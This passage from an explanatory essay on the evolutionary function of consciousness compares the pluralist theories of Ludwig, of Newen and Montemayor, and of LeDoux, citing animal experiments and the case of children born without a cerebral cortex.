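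In Block's comparison, an engineer can use the water's pressure and flow to explain how it runs a hydraulic computer. Nobody can yet explain in a similar way how the painfulness of a burn, as opposed to the firing of neurons, keeps a hand off the stove. A physicalist would answer that the painfulness is the firing, and so has whatever effects the firing has. That may be true, but then the identity connects experience with the gain in efficiency, and natural selection does not explain the identity.

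### Several kinds of consciousness

The search for a single function may also be a mistake. Ludwig (2022) argues that consciousness does different things in different tasks. In vision, for example, it may help people understand complicated images and combine information over longer distances and times. An advantage of this view is that an experience that plays no part in planning isn't automatically a counterexample, because it may have a different function.

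Newen and Montemayor distinguish three forms of consciousness, each with its own function. Basic arousal, which they think is the oldest, includes pain, hunger and fear, and it alarms the animal when its body is in danger. General alertness is the ability to focus on one thing among several, and it helps animals learn new rules and make decisions. Reflexive consciousness is awareness of oneself or others as having beliefs and desires, and it makes long-term planning possible. They regard it as a special case of general alertness, not a new kind of experience.

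Their evidence for separating the first two includes an experiment on anaesthetised macaques. When researchers electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, the monkeys woke up and reacted to painful stimuli but were not alert enough for tasks that needed focused attention. When the stimulation stopped, they lapsed back into anaesthesia. For reflexive consciousness, Newen and Montemayor cite a test in which monkeys had to remember a picture and could take a small, certain reward instead of risking a wrong answer. They took it more often after a long delay, as though they knew they had forgotten the picture.

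Newen and Montemayor accept that a person pulls her hand off a hot stove before she feels the pain. They think the pain matters afterwards, because it keeps her from touching the stove again, makes her protect the hand while it heals, and works as a general warning for many kinds of injury, including new ones. They also think it lets her learn from a single burn, whereas unconscious learning by association typically takes many trials.

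LeDoux disagrees with them about some of the key evidence. He says unconscious processes control an animal's instinctive and reflexive efforts to recover from an injury, so these efforts don't show that it feels pain. When a rat freezes in front of a threat, he thinks one set of circuits produces the freezing while a different set would produce any feeling of fear. On this view, a lasting unconscious signal from an injured hand could protect the hand as well as pain does.

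LeDoux is a pluralist too, but he divides consciousness differently, following the psychologist Endel Tulving. Anoetic consciousness is a tacit sense that one's body and thoughts are familiar and one's own. Noetic consciousness is explicit awareness of facts and objects, and autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as existing over time. He suggests that anoetic feelings of "rightness" made early mammals more flexible than their ancestors in looking for food or mates. In primates, noetic consciousness may have developed along with mental models that predict the results of actions. He calls his ideas about animal consciousness speculative.

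The two theories conflict over children born without a cerebral cortex, who seem to show comfort and distress. Newen and Montemayor hold that these children have basic arousal and therefore have experiences. LeDoux thinks that even anoetic consciousness depends on the cortex, and that the children's reactions show only that they are awake and responsive. Until researchers can settle cases like this, it will be hard to say which kinds of consciousness exist, let alone how each one makes cognition more efficient.

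Having several functions to choose from also makes a theory easier to protect from contrary evidence, because a theorist can appeal to another function when the evidence counts against one. Each proposed function still has to pass the four tests separately. Pluralism helps least with the last test. If pain evolved as an alarm and vision became conscious because it helps with planning, their different functions don't explain why both feel like something.
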